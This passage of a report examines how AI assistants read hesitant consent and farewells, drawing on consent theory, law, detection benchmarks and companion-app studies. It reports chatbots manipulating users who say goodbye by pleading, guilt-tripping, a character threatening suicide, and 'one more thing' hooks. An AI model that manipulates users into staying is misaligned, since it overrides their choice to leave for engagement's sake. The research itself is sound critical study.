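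Chwang goes further and argues that participants may sometimes waive their right to withdraw. He describes a study of a safe drug so expensive that the researcher can't afford to lose anyone, in which each participant has to wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. The researcher can't run the study without a guarantee that nobody will take the clip off. In his view, refusing to let participants waive the right limits the autonomy it is supposed to protect, because people can choose to trade a right for something they want more.

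These objections show that the first premise isn't true of every agreement, but both concern people who knowingly bind themselves to someone who is relying on them. Chwang defends holding research participants to an agreement only if they explicitly agreed to stay, not if they were told they could leave or were told nothing. A user who asks an assistant to send an email hasn't promised it anything, and it loses nothing if she changes her mind, so even on Chwang's view she keeps, by default, her right to withdraw.

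A user could try to give up her right to change her mind. Suppose she writes, "Send the email at noon, even if I get cold feet," and at 11:55 adds, "ugh, I don't know." She told the assistant to disregard this kind of doubt, so there is a reasonable case for sending the email. The case is much weaker if she writes "no, stop," because nobody else is relying on her earlier instruction and she can cancel it as easily as she gave it.

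Most of Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons also apply to users to some degree. A user can't know how a dark role-play will feel until she is in it. She usually knows less than the developer about what happens to the things she discloses. One person leaving makes little difference to a company with millions of users. The concern about bodies mostly doesn't apply, which makes the case for users weaker than the case for trial participants. But a user leaving also does far less harm than a participant leaving a trial.

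The second premise is that reluctance is evidence that permission has lapsed or narrowed. This is true on average, but the evidence is often weak in a particular case. Even replies that began with "well" were sometimes acceptances in the telephone calls Kendrick and Torreira studied. The evidence is weaker still when the sign of reluctance has another obvious cause, as with the woman whose muscles resisted involuntarily.

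A person may also be undecided, so her permission hasn't lapsed but hasn't clearly continued either. Whether the assistant can go ahead then depends largely on which permission it is relying on. If she asked for help with a long report and now sounds unsure about one paragraph, her original request still covers the rest. But if the assistant has just asked "Shall I send it?", it has reopened the decision, and if she only half-answers, it can't rely on her earlier agreement.

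A chat assistant can usually check whether a user still agrees by asking a one-line question that the user can answer in one word. An agent working overnight while its user sleeps can't check so easily. Asking can also put pressure on people. Some critics think researchers shouldn't even ask participants why they are leaving. Schaefer and Wertheimer disagree, and think giving someone reasons to stay is generally compatible with respecting her. But they warn that persuasion can become more like bullying when one side has more knowledge or status, and that participants may hear a suggestion as an order. Asking "Do you want to keep going?" carries less of this risk than asking "Are you sure you want to stop?"

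Stopping can also cause harm. Schaefer and Wertheimer give the example of a man who agrees to help a friend move a bureau. He was free to refuse, but he shouldn't let go halfway down the stairs. Similarly, suppose a user types "hmm, wait" while an agent is moving her files to a new drive. The agent may do more harm by stopping immediately, leaving half the files in each place, than by finishing the current file and then pausing.

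The argument also depends on the unstated premise that acting without permission would be worse than the trouble of checking. In the earlier example of 100 invented users, five of the 14 who hedged did not want their email sent. Asking all 14 a short question could prevent five unwanted emails, which seems well worth it if the emails are resignations. If the assistant were only about to play another song, it could play it and let the user skip it.

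With that premise added, the argument holds up for serious or irreversible steps. Its conclusion is that a soft sign of reluctance usually doesn't undo an agreement by itself, but is a reason to stop relying on the agreement for the doubtful step until the person has answered.

### Is consent a state of mind or something people communicate?

Philosophers disagree about what consent is, and the answer affects when an unspoken withdrawal takes effect. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) sets out the two main views: that consent is a mental act, a choice a person makes internally, or that it is a communicative act, in which a person gives someone else permission by expressing it.

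Suppose a user tells an assistant to send an email in ten minutes, and after five minutes she silently decides against it. If consent is a state of mind, she has withdrawn it, and the assistant will act without her consent however carefully it has read her messages. If consent is something people communicate, her permission stands until she expresses the change. Asking "Can you leave it in my drafts?" would express it, even without a "no," but a long pause that the assistant never detects would not.

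Singh notes that the mental view doesn't explain how a private thought could give another person permission. The communicative view has trouble with mistakes. If the user meant to press "save" but pressed "send," she communicated a permission she never meant to give.

Singh describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. Someone does wrong by causing harm without the other person's true mental consent, but is culpable for acting without believing that the consent exists. If an assistant sends the email after the user has silently changed her mind, it has therefore done something she didn't permit, though nobody could fairly blame it or its developer. If she had written "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine," the assistant would have had a reason to doubt her consent, and sending the email without asking would be harder to excuse.

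The two views lead to much the same behavior in practice. A hedge matters on the mental view because it is evidence of what she wants, and on the communicative view because it may leave her permission incomplete. Either way, the obvious response is to ask her whether she still wants to go ahead. The views differ mostly when she gives no sign of reluctance, and then an assistant has nothing to respond to.

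### Who has to be clear?

Courts and regulators have to decide who bears the risk when someone's wishes are unclear. In the United States, police must stop interrogating a suspect who asks for a lawyer. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an ambiguous request, in this case "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer," does not have this effect. Writing for the Court, Justice O'Connor reasoned that if officers had to stop whenever a remark was unclear, they would have to make difficult guesses about what the suspect wanted and could lose evidence if they guessed wrong. She thought that asking the suspect to clarify would often be good practice, but she did not require it.

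All nine justices agreed that the conviction should stand, but according to Police Magazine, four wanted officers to stop and clarify the suspect's wishes before going on. The magazine also notes that lower courts applied the Court's approach to the right to silence. The Supreme Court did the same in *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010), where a suspect had said almost nothing for nearly three hours. The majority held that his silence had not invoked his right to remain silent.

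*Davis* is a weak precedent for letting an assistant carry on after an ambiguous remark, even though it allows police to do so. The Court was worried about officers having to guess what a suspect meant, and an assistant can usually ask. Swearingen recounts in *Davis v. United States* that the agents did ask Davis whether he was requesting a lawyer, and he said he was not. When he later asked for one clearly, they stopped.

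European data protection law puts more of the burden on the party that wants permission. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent to use someone's personal data needs an "unambiguous" indication of that person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) also quotes Article 7(3), which lets the person withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. If the same standard applied to emails, "um, ok" might not count as consent, and the user would have nothing to withdraw. But hesitation does not count as withdrawal under the GDPR, so someone who has clearly agreed still has to do something to take it back.

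The US rule on automated calls and texts lies between these positions. Under the version the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2024, people can revoke consent by any reasonable method that clearly expresses a wish to stop. Texting back "stop," "quit" or "cancel" always counts. Other replies count if a reasonable person would understand them as a request to stop. The sender may text once to ask whether the person meant every kind of message or only some, and must stop them all if she doesn't answer. The Commission later postponed one part of the rule and considered changing others, so the details may have changed.

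The two rules differ most in how they treat silence. Police may continue an interrogation if the suspect says nothing, whereas an advertiser must stop sending messages if the person ignores its clarifying text. The Court was concerned about hampering criminal investigations, but a person loses very little by missing an advertisement. An assistant that gets no answer to "Shall I send it?" is closer to the advertiser, because waiting rarely does much harm and the user can still say yes later.

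### When the user gives the instructions

The concept of consent fits some of an assistant's behavior better than the rest. A research participant consents to something the researcher wants to do to her. A user who says "book me a flight to Oslo" is pursuing her own goal, so it sounds odd to say that she consents to the booking. Singh mentions a legal maxim that a request can imply consent, so the concept has some application here, but it is more useful to ask what the user is requesting now.

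This means stopping can do more harm. A research participant who leaves a study usually loses little, which is one reason researchers can stop at small signs of dissent. If an assistant abandons the Oslo booking because the user sounded doubtful about the airline, it disrupts her plan, and the fare may rise before she books another flight. The low threshold for stopping that suits a child in a research session would therefore make the assistant stop too often when the user still wants to go. The goal is faithful enactment, which means carrying out the user's actual decision, including "not that airline."

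Consent applies more directly when the system makes a request of the user, as when a companion app asks about her childhood, a shopping assistant recommends a more expensive plan, or a chatbot keeps a conversation going after she has started to leave. She doesn't owe any of them an answer. Research ethics is a much better guide in these cases, including its advice to treat disengagement as possible dissent.

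A user can't give permission on other people's behalf. Singh gives the example of Alice, whose software agent posts a picture of her with her friends. Alice can authorize the agent to act for her, but her friends also have to agree to the sharing. If one of them replies "haha, maybe not my best angle," Alice's enthusiasm isn't enough to justify sharing the picture.

### Affirmative consent in the design of technology

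Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, have borrowed a stricter standard from feminist work on sexual consent. In *Yes* (2021), Im, Dimond and colleagues describe affirmative consent as a rule that anyone who wants to interact with another person must ask first and go ahead only after getting a wholehearted yes. They apply the rule to social media and say that consent should be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome.

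The conditions are fairly easy to apply to an assistant. If a user agrees to share her location only because the app keeps asking, her agreement isn't voluntary. She isn't informed if she thinks a message will go to her drafts when it will go to her manager. Consent is revertible if she can take it back, and specific if a yes to one email doesn't cover the next. It is unburdensome if she can give, refuse or withdraw it without much effort.

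A voice feature for Amazon's Alexa shows that a system can ask for permission and still handle consent poorly. When an outside app requested personal data, Alexa listed the data and told the user to say "I approve" or "no." Seymour and colleagues describe earlier criticisms that the eight-second limit for responding put users under pressure and that speech could convey little information in that time. Critics also noted that users had to withdraw permission through a different process from the one they had used to give it, which made saying yes easier than taking it back. A user might sensibly answer "um, what does it need my number for?", but that was neither of the replies Alexa had suggested.

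The five conditions can also conflict. Seymour and colleagues mention a proposal to borrow a practice from BDSM communities, in which partners periodically check whether an interaction still meets their expectations. Regular check-ins make consent easier to revert. But one of the main themes from the paper's panel of voice assistant experts was that designers should minimize the number of consent decisions people make. A user who has to confirm every step may start saying yes without listening to the question, which would make her yes poor evidence that she agrees.

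## How well can AI systems recognize reluctance?

An assistant must notice reluctance before it can respond by checking with the user or stopping. Researchers have seldom tested this skill directly. They have tested whether voice systems stay quiet while a user pauses, and whether programs can identify text messages from people who are dissatisfied, resisting advice or trying to leave.

### Waiting through a pause

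A voice assistant may mistake a pause for the end of a turn and respond to "I guess" before the user adds "yeah, maybe that's fine." Full-duplex models, which listen while they speak, should make this mistake less often.

These models divide time into chunks, some as short as 80 milliseconds. In each chunk, the model takes in the latest audio from the user and produces either speech or silence. With 80-millisecond chunks, it can decide whether to start talking about a dozen times a second, using the words so far as well as the silence.

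The pause-handling test measures how often a model starts replying before the user has finished. Researchers play the model recordings in which the user pauses partway through a turn. The model passes if it stays silent or only says something like "mm-hm". Its take-over rate is the share of pauses in which it starts a real reply.

In *FLEXI*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four voice systems, using questions that a language model wrote and a synthetic voice read aloud. Google's Gemini took over in 84% of the pauses, Vita1.5 in 92%, Freeze-Omni in 94% and Moshi in 55%. But in a separate test of ordinary turn-taking, Moshi started talking 79% of the time before the user had finished.

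Voice models that interrupt fewer pauses often take longer to reply. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned two turn-based voice models into full-duplex ones and varied the length of the audio chunks. With 80-millisecond chunks, the version based on Qwen3-Omni replied about half a second after the user finished, but it interrupted 79% of pauses. With chunks of about a second, it interrupted 38% of pauses and took 1.4 seconds to reply.

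The other model, based on LLaMA-Omni 2, took over in only about a quarter of the pauses when it used the shortest chunks, and longer chunks didn't lower that rate. So chunk length can't be the whole explanation.

Training data also affects how a model responds to pauses. Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, built a model that chooses every 80 milliseconds whether to keep listening, start speaking, keep speaking or stop. They trained one version with Fisher, a collection of telephone conversations, and one without it. Adding Fisher cut the average delay before a reply from 0.54 to 0.40 seconds. It also raised the take-over rate, which measures how often the model takes the turn, from 38% to 68% on synthetic pauses and from 43% to 67% on pauses in real conversations.

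Their explanation is that fast-paced talk teaches a model to respond to silence, whereas the version trained without Fisher waits for words that suggest the user has finished. This makes sense because gaps between turns on the telephone are usually short, so training data from telephone calls will often contain a brief silence followed by the other person's reply.

Still, some models are both fairly quick and patient. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Lychee-FD took over in 10% of synthetic pauses and still answered 98% of finished turns, after 0.84 seconds on average. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which Chang and colleagues tested, was about as patient but failed to answer a quarter of finished turns.

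The exact figures are less reliable than the differences within each paper. For Freeze-Omni, Ge and colleagues reported a take-over rate of 94%, Chen and colleagues reported 64%, and Chang and colleagues reported 31%, even though the last two groups both used synthetic pauses from the same benchmark.

People don't score perfectly on this test. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (Soltani and Boulianne, 2026) applied it to recordings of French speakers, counting pauses of more than 0.7 seconds. In casual telephone calls, mostly between friends and relatives, the other person took over in 19% of the pauses. In hotel-booking conversations, where a human operator pretended to be a machine, the figure was 4%. Freeze-Omni took over in 54% of the pauses in both sets.

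Some simple systems that convert speech to text and back had take-over rates between 6% and 21%, close to the human rates. But they needed about eight seconds to answer a finished turn, so their take-over rates may have been low only because they were slow to respond.

A system must wait through a pause to recognize reluctance, but waiting is not enough. A system that always waited three seconds would do well on the pause test without using the user's words. It would receive all of "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine" and could still treat it as a plain yes, much as the commercial voice systems described earlier enrolled a sarcastic caller as a volunteer.

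Voice models can also acknowledge what a user has said and then ignore it. In *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), simulated users interrupted voice models with new information, and no model handled more than half of the cases correctly. In one example, the assistant acknowledged that the user was avoiding caffeine and then recommended a drink that contained it.

### Dissatisfaction and indirect answers in text

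A program that reads typed messages has no pauses to wait through, but it usually receives only the words. Researchers have tested how well such programs assign several labels that overlap with reluctance.

Dissatisfaction overlaps the least with reluctance. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Programs had to tell from a user's next message whether the user had marked the previous reply. They were scored on how well they ranked messages that followed a dissatisfying reply above the rest. About 18% of the 824 messages followed such a reply, so guessing would score about 18%. The best programs scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26%.

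When GPT-5.1 also received ChatGPT's previous reply, its score fell to about 20%. The researchers think it may have mistaken changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In one case, ChatGPT had been explaining how to build a search function, and the user's next message was just a line of code, which GPT-5.1 wrongly classed as dissatisfaction. A system for detecting reluctance would face the same difficulty, since people sometimes change the subject to escape a topic and sometimes because they have thought of something else.

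Some programs did better when they compared a message with the same user's previous one. One that looked for unusual messages improved from 20% to 33%. A short message on its own may just be how someone types, but a sudden change in style is more informative. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then followed up with the single word "SHORTER". The researchers didn't find a clear benefit in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although they had only six to 26 conversations in each.

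Even a system that detected dissatisfaction perfectly would be poor at detecting reluctance. The user who typed "SHORTER" disliked the reply but wanted to carry on, while the woman with the resignation email might love the draft and still not want to send it. Dissatisfaction is more useful to developers as feedback on a model's replies.

Indirect answers to yes-or-no questions are more relevant, because people often decline things that way. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) collected 438 questions and indirect answers from film and television subtitles. In one, "You hungry?" gets the reply "Just black coffee for me", which they labeled as a no. They also had labels for a conditional yes and for answers that are neither yes nor no, don't fit the question, or need more context.

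Two experts independently labeled 100 of the English pairs. Their agreement was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers kept only the yes and no labels. The experts agreed much less about the answers in between, which would include many reluctant replies.

GPT-4o-mini also did not do well at labeling indirect answers. Winkler and colleagues had the model write questions and indirect answers and label them. When a researcher relabeled 100 of the English pairs, the model's labels matched the researcher's 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But if experts can't agree on what an answer means, it is hard to say which label is correct.

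The definition of "yes" is a bigger problem for detecting reluctance because it includes weak forms such as "maybe yes". "I guess... yeah, maybe that's fine" would probably count as a yes, so a program could get every label right and still send the email despite the user's reluctance.

### Resistance and disengagement

Some of the labels closest to reluctance come from counseling. In *RECAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 23,930 messages that clients wrote to licensed counselors on a Chinese text platform. Annotators labeled each message as cooperative or as one of 13 kinds of resistance to what the counselor had just said or suggested. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, noticeably higher than for the indirect answers. The annotators all had master's-level training in psychology and spent more than three days learning the labels.

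Three of the 13 labels resemble soft signs of reluctance. "Reluctance" covers replies such as "I understand what I should do, but I need to think it over." "Minimum Talk" covers very short replies such as "Okay...", and "Limit Setting" covers attempts to put off a topic, such as asking to talk about something else today. These three labels make up about 24% of the resistant messages. Several of the others cover behavior that is much less like reluctance. A client who blames her husband for their arguments, or tells the counselor that a suggestion is empty, may be quite willing to keep talking.

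Li and colleagues trained a small language model on these labels. It found 90% of the resistant messages, and 90% of the messages it flagged were resistant. GPT-4o, given no examples, found only 63%, though most of the messages it flagged were also resistant. Telling the 13 kinds of resistance apart was harder. The trained model chose the right label 68% of the time and GPT-4o 48%.

The trained model sometimes missed resistance when the client didn't use an openly negative phrase. In one exchange, a counselor recommended meditation and the client replied, "Maybe only the methods that suit me will work." The model often mistook replies like this for cooperation, which is worrying for an assistant that needs to recognize hedges and indirect refusals.

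Human counselors can also miss these signs. In a small study of 62 counselors, some revised their replies to resistant clients after seeing the model's label and explanation. Their replies improved, while those of counselors who revised without this help did not. One counselor said they sometimes missed signs of resistance when working alone.

Intent to disengage is the label closest to wanting to leave a conversation. *MAD-detect* (Chuang, 2024) collected 1,170 Chinese conversations that pairs of people wrote from prompts, some of which told one person to act unwilling to talk or to help. The writers marked the turns in which they had lost focus, were trying to quit, or were changing the subject to disrupt the conversation. These made up about 12% of all turns.

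Chuang's best program found 59% of the marked turns, and 56% of its flags were right. Both figures come from conversations that contained some disengagement, so the flags would probably be right less often in ordinary chats, many of which contain none. People pretending to be unwilling may also show it differently from people who really are.

Chuang suggests that when the program detects disengagement, a system could change the topic or offer more engaging content to win back the user's interest. That purpose can conflict with respecting a user's wish to leave, but an assistant could also use the program to help it let the user go.

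### Whose judgment the labels record

The counseling model's scores look much better than those for dissatisfaction or disengagement, which may be partly due to who supplied the labels. The counseling annotators worked from the messages, so they could only label resistance visible in the text. ChatGPT users marked their own dissatisfaction, and Chuang's writers marked their own wish to leave, but those feelings might not have shown in the text at all.

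The trained counseling model's 90% therefore measures how well it matches trained annotators. It doesn't show that the model found 90% of the clients who felt reluctant. If a client hid her reluctance so well that the annotators labeled her message as cooperative, the model would get credit for missing it too.

Other differences may also explain part of the gap. Saito and colleagues had only 824 messages, far fewer than the counseling study, and the two studies used different measures. But even with more data and stronger models, a system can't detect a feeling if nothing in the conversation indicates it.

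### Why most flags can be wrong

The proportion of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common reluctance is. In the labeled counseling messages, 43% were resistant. When Li and colleagues ran their trained model on 793 other counseling sessions, it flagged only 17% of the messages. If its error rates were the same as before, about 12% of all messages in those sessions were resistant, and only about 62% of its flags were correct, compared with 90% on the labeled messages. The proportion would have fallen because there were more cooperative messages to flag by mistake, even though the model could tell the two kinds of message apart as well as before.

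Reluctance may be rarer still in everyday conversations with an assistant. If users were reluctant in 50 of 1,000 turns, a detector that caught 80% of those turns and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 950 would raise 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of its flags would be right.

A flag still raises the probability that the user is reluctant from 5% to 30%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1%. But if the assistant treated every flag as a withdrawal, it would stop 95 times when the user wanted to continue and 40 times when they didn't.

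There are 95 false alarms for every 40 correct flags. If responding to a flag always prevents the harm of ignoring a reluctant user, responding to every flag does more good than harm only when that harm is more than about 2.4 times the harm of bothering a willing user. Asking a short question before sending a resignation email easily meets that condition, but abandoning a flight booking may not.

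Suppose the developer made the detector stricter, so that it caught only half of the reluctant turns but wrongly flagged just 2% of the others. It would raise 44 flags, and 25 of them, or 57%, would be correct. Users would see far fewer needless questions, but the assistant would miss 25 reluctant turns instead of 10. Choosing between these settings partly means deciding how readily the assistant should intervene, which is separate from how well it can detect reluctance.

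An assistant may do better to vary its response with the situation. Suppose reluctance is more common just after the assistant asks "Shall I send it?", with 200 of every 1,000 replies being reluctant. The original detector would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 80 of the other 800 replies, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. The assistant would then have good reason to take a hesitant answer to that question more seriously than a "hmm" while the user is choosing a font.

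## What do AI systems do when a user says goodbye?

A goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" is one of the easiest signs of withdrawal to recognize, so the system's reply depends less on how well it detects reluctance than on how its developers built it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied these replies in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants.

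The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since anyone can just close the window. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". On Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, 23.2% of 2,650 conversations contained one. The figure was 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study in which people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. In some groups of the longest conversations, more than half contained one.

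A list of set goodbye phrases would probably miss a message like "anyway, I should probably make dinner", so more users may have signaled that they were leaving than were counted.

### How companion apps reply

De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell from a prepared list, and recorded the chatbot's reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

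The rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none. The reported average of 37.4% covers only the five apps that produced manipulative replies (374 out of 1,000 replies). With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, much as the companion chatbot Day did. In 21%, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question. Another 16% held out something the user would miss, such as a selfie, and 13% described holding the user back. Only 3% carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.)

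That last figure suggests that the apps rarely missed the farewell. Nearly all the manipulative replies addressed it and tried to change the user's mind, which makes them a form of pursuit.

The audit doesn't show what causes the behavior. It could be a developer's instructions or training that rewards engagement. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may be possessive because their creators made them that way.

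### Whether the tactics work

To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people each chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then notified them that the required time was over and had them send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then click "End Conversation" or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes.

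| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterward | Average seconds spent afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye (control group) | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

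All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The study reports the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, which sounds large partly because the control group sent almost no messages. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds. That is a short delay on one evening, but an app can reply this way every time the user tries to leave.

The hint was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Because of this wording, anyone who wanted to know what the thing was had to send at least one more message.

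Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people in the conversation. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a short retort and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. But participants gave these ratings after the chat, so their behavior in its last minutes may have affected how they remembered feeling.

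The researchers also read 250 of the conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant wrote at least one more message. They sorted the responses into groups that could overlap. Participants restated the wish to leave in 75.4% of the conversations, replied politely in 42.8%, continued out of curiosity in 30.5%, and reacted negatively in 14.8%. After Jessie grabbed one participant's arm, the participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", after Jessie begged them to stay.

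These figures exclude everyone who left without sending another message, so they don't mean that three-quarters of all participants repeated their goodbye. They do show that extra messages are a poor measure of whether people want to continue. A company that counted messages would record "I said I'm leaving" as engagement, and training a model to raise that count could reward replies that make people say goodbye twice.

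A friendly reply after a farewell is weak evidence that the user has changed her mind. Leaving without answering someone's last remark can seem rude, and many participants answered Jessie out of politeness even though they could have ended the conversation with a button.

### Short acquaintance and the cost to companies

A third study, with 1,160 participants, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye and found that it worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation. The hint raised curiosity, from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale in the longer conversations, but people who saw it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the control group did. So this tactic doesn't need much of a relationship to work, but the study was too short to show what happens after months.

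De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether manipulative farewells would drive customers away. They showed 1,137 people a single exchange from a fictional app and asked how they would react. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply. It was 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 70 when it begged the user to stay, and 60 when it complained about not getting an answer.

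After the hint it was 43, not significantly different from the figure after the neutral reply. The hint also didn't make people more likely to criticize the app to others, hold the company liable or think it deserved a lawsuit, but they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the tactic without minding it enough to leave. A company that dropped only the tactics that drove customers away would therefore keep the hint, which held people longest.

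*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when 34 people compared manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Participants readily objected to clear violations, such as sexualized role-play, but often missed tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot behavior, or accepted them as normal. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or entertaining.

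The farewell experiments have important limits. The participants were paid, had only just started using the chatbot, and said goodbye because the software prompted them to. Some may not have wanted to leave yet, while others may have wanted to finish and collect their money. In the audit, the "user" was a language model, and the apps may have changed since 2025. The farewells were all fairly direct, so the audit doesn't show how an app would respond to a user who only hints that she has to go.

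### Long relationships with companions

Newer interviews show some of what happens over longer periods. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that ended nearly every turn with a question. One woman who had decided to delete her companion app said the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another participant tried to break up with a character on Character.ai, which a different user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book, and the character threatened to kill itself if she left.

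Some participants used general assistants as partners. When one man left for school, ChatGPT told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. This reply let him go, and a friend might well say the same, but it also gave him a reason to come back.

Chen and Hiniker can't say how common any of this is, because they had only 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, and the participants chose which chats to share. Still, the participants' accounts suggest that guilt matters more than it seemed to in the 15-minute experiment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also quotes Replika users describing "guilt and shame" about deleting or neglecting a companion.

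Ending a relationship is a bigger step than ending a chat, and apps may need to handle it differently. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, finds that people reached closure more easily when they chose the ending themselves and it was clearly final. A companion that pleads with a user to reconsider makes the ending less final.

### Engagement hooks in general assistants

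General assistants can prolong conversations too. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general-purpose models for nine undesirable social behaviors. One was the engagement hook, defined as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Ending a message on a cliffhanger would count, and so would telling a user that the assistant is always there for her.

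The study used 969 opening messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten from real ones. Each model replied once to each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. Across all nine behaviors, the violation rate ranged from 13.8% for Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3, which was released 19 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5's was 28.6%.

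Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate of engagement hooks, and the highest rate was more than 50 percentage points above it. Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in 36% of the relevant checks, and letting it reason at length before replying lowered this only to 34%. These rates would be lower in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues checked each message only for behaviors that ChatGPT or one of three older models had already shown in reply to it.

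Slightly rewording a user's message also changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any of the nine behaviors. Human annotators agreed with each other on 95% of a small sample of possible hooks. The automated judges agreed with the annotators less often, Claude Opus 4.6 in 82.5% of cases and GPT-5.4, which the researchers tried as an alternative, in only 57.5%.

This test mostly covers how conversations begin. The researchers also tested 229 longer conversations but didn't select them for farewells. A model that adds a needless question to its first reply might still say a simple goodbye when the user leaves. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, includes a conversation in which the user wants to leave and asks for a receipt. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provided the receipt and didn't try to keep the user there. This is encouraging, but one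 conversation can't show how often general assistants resist a goodbye.

### A chatbot that offers to stop

Flourish's 200 acceptable replies show that a companion app can let people leave. MIBot, a chatbot for smokers who feel torn about quitting, goes further and offers to end the conversation. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, 2025) built it with GPT-4o to follow motivational interviewing, a counseling approach in which clients work out their own reasons to change.

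While MIBot talks with a client, a second copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation and judges whether either side wants to end it. If so, MIBot summarizes the discussion and asks whether the client wants to continue. If the client does, the conversation resumes.

This procedure limits the harm of a false alarm. If the second model mistakes "I guess that's about it for the mornings" for a wish to leave, the client can say that she wants to go on. The procedure is less suitable after a plain goodbye, because the client has to sit through a summary and answer a question before she can go. Summaries are customary in this kind of counseling, but a user who has asked an assistant for a recipe doesn't need one.

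Ali and colleagues tested MIBot with 106 smokers. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a 10-point scale. That result concerns the counseling as a whole, so it isn't evidence that the ending procedure works well.

### What the law requires

American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with telling users they are talking to an AI, responding to suicidal users and protecting children. Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

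Hawaii's law addresses leaving most directly. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), in force since July 14, 2026, bars a company from allowing a companion to generate outputs "to discourage disengagement" if the company knows or is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would seem to break this rule. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is a harder case, since a company could argue that the reply wasn't meant to discourage anyone from leaving. The act doesn't give users a right to sue over violations.

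California takes a weaker approach. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging increased engagement. The enacted list of duties toward minors doesn't include that requirement.

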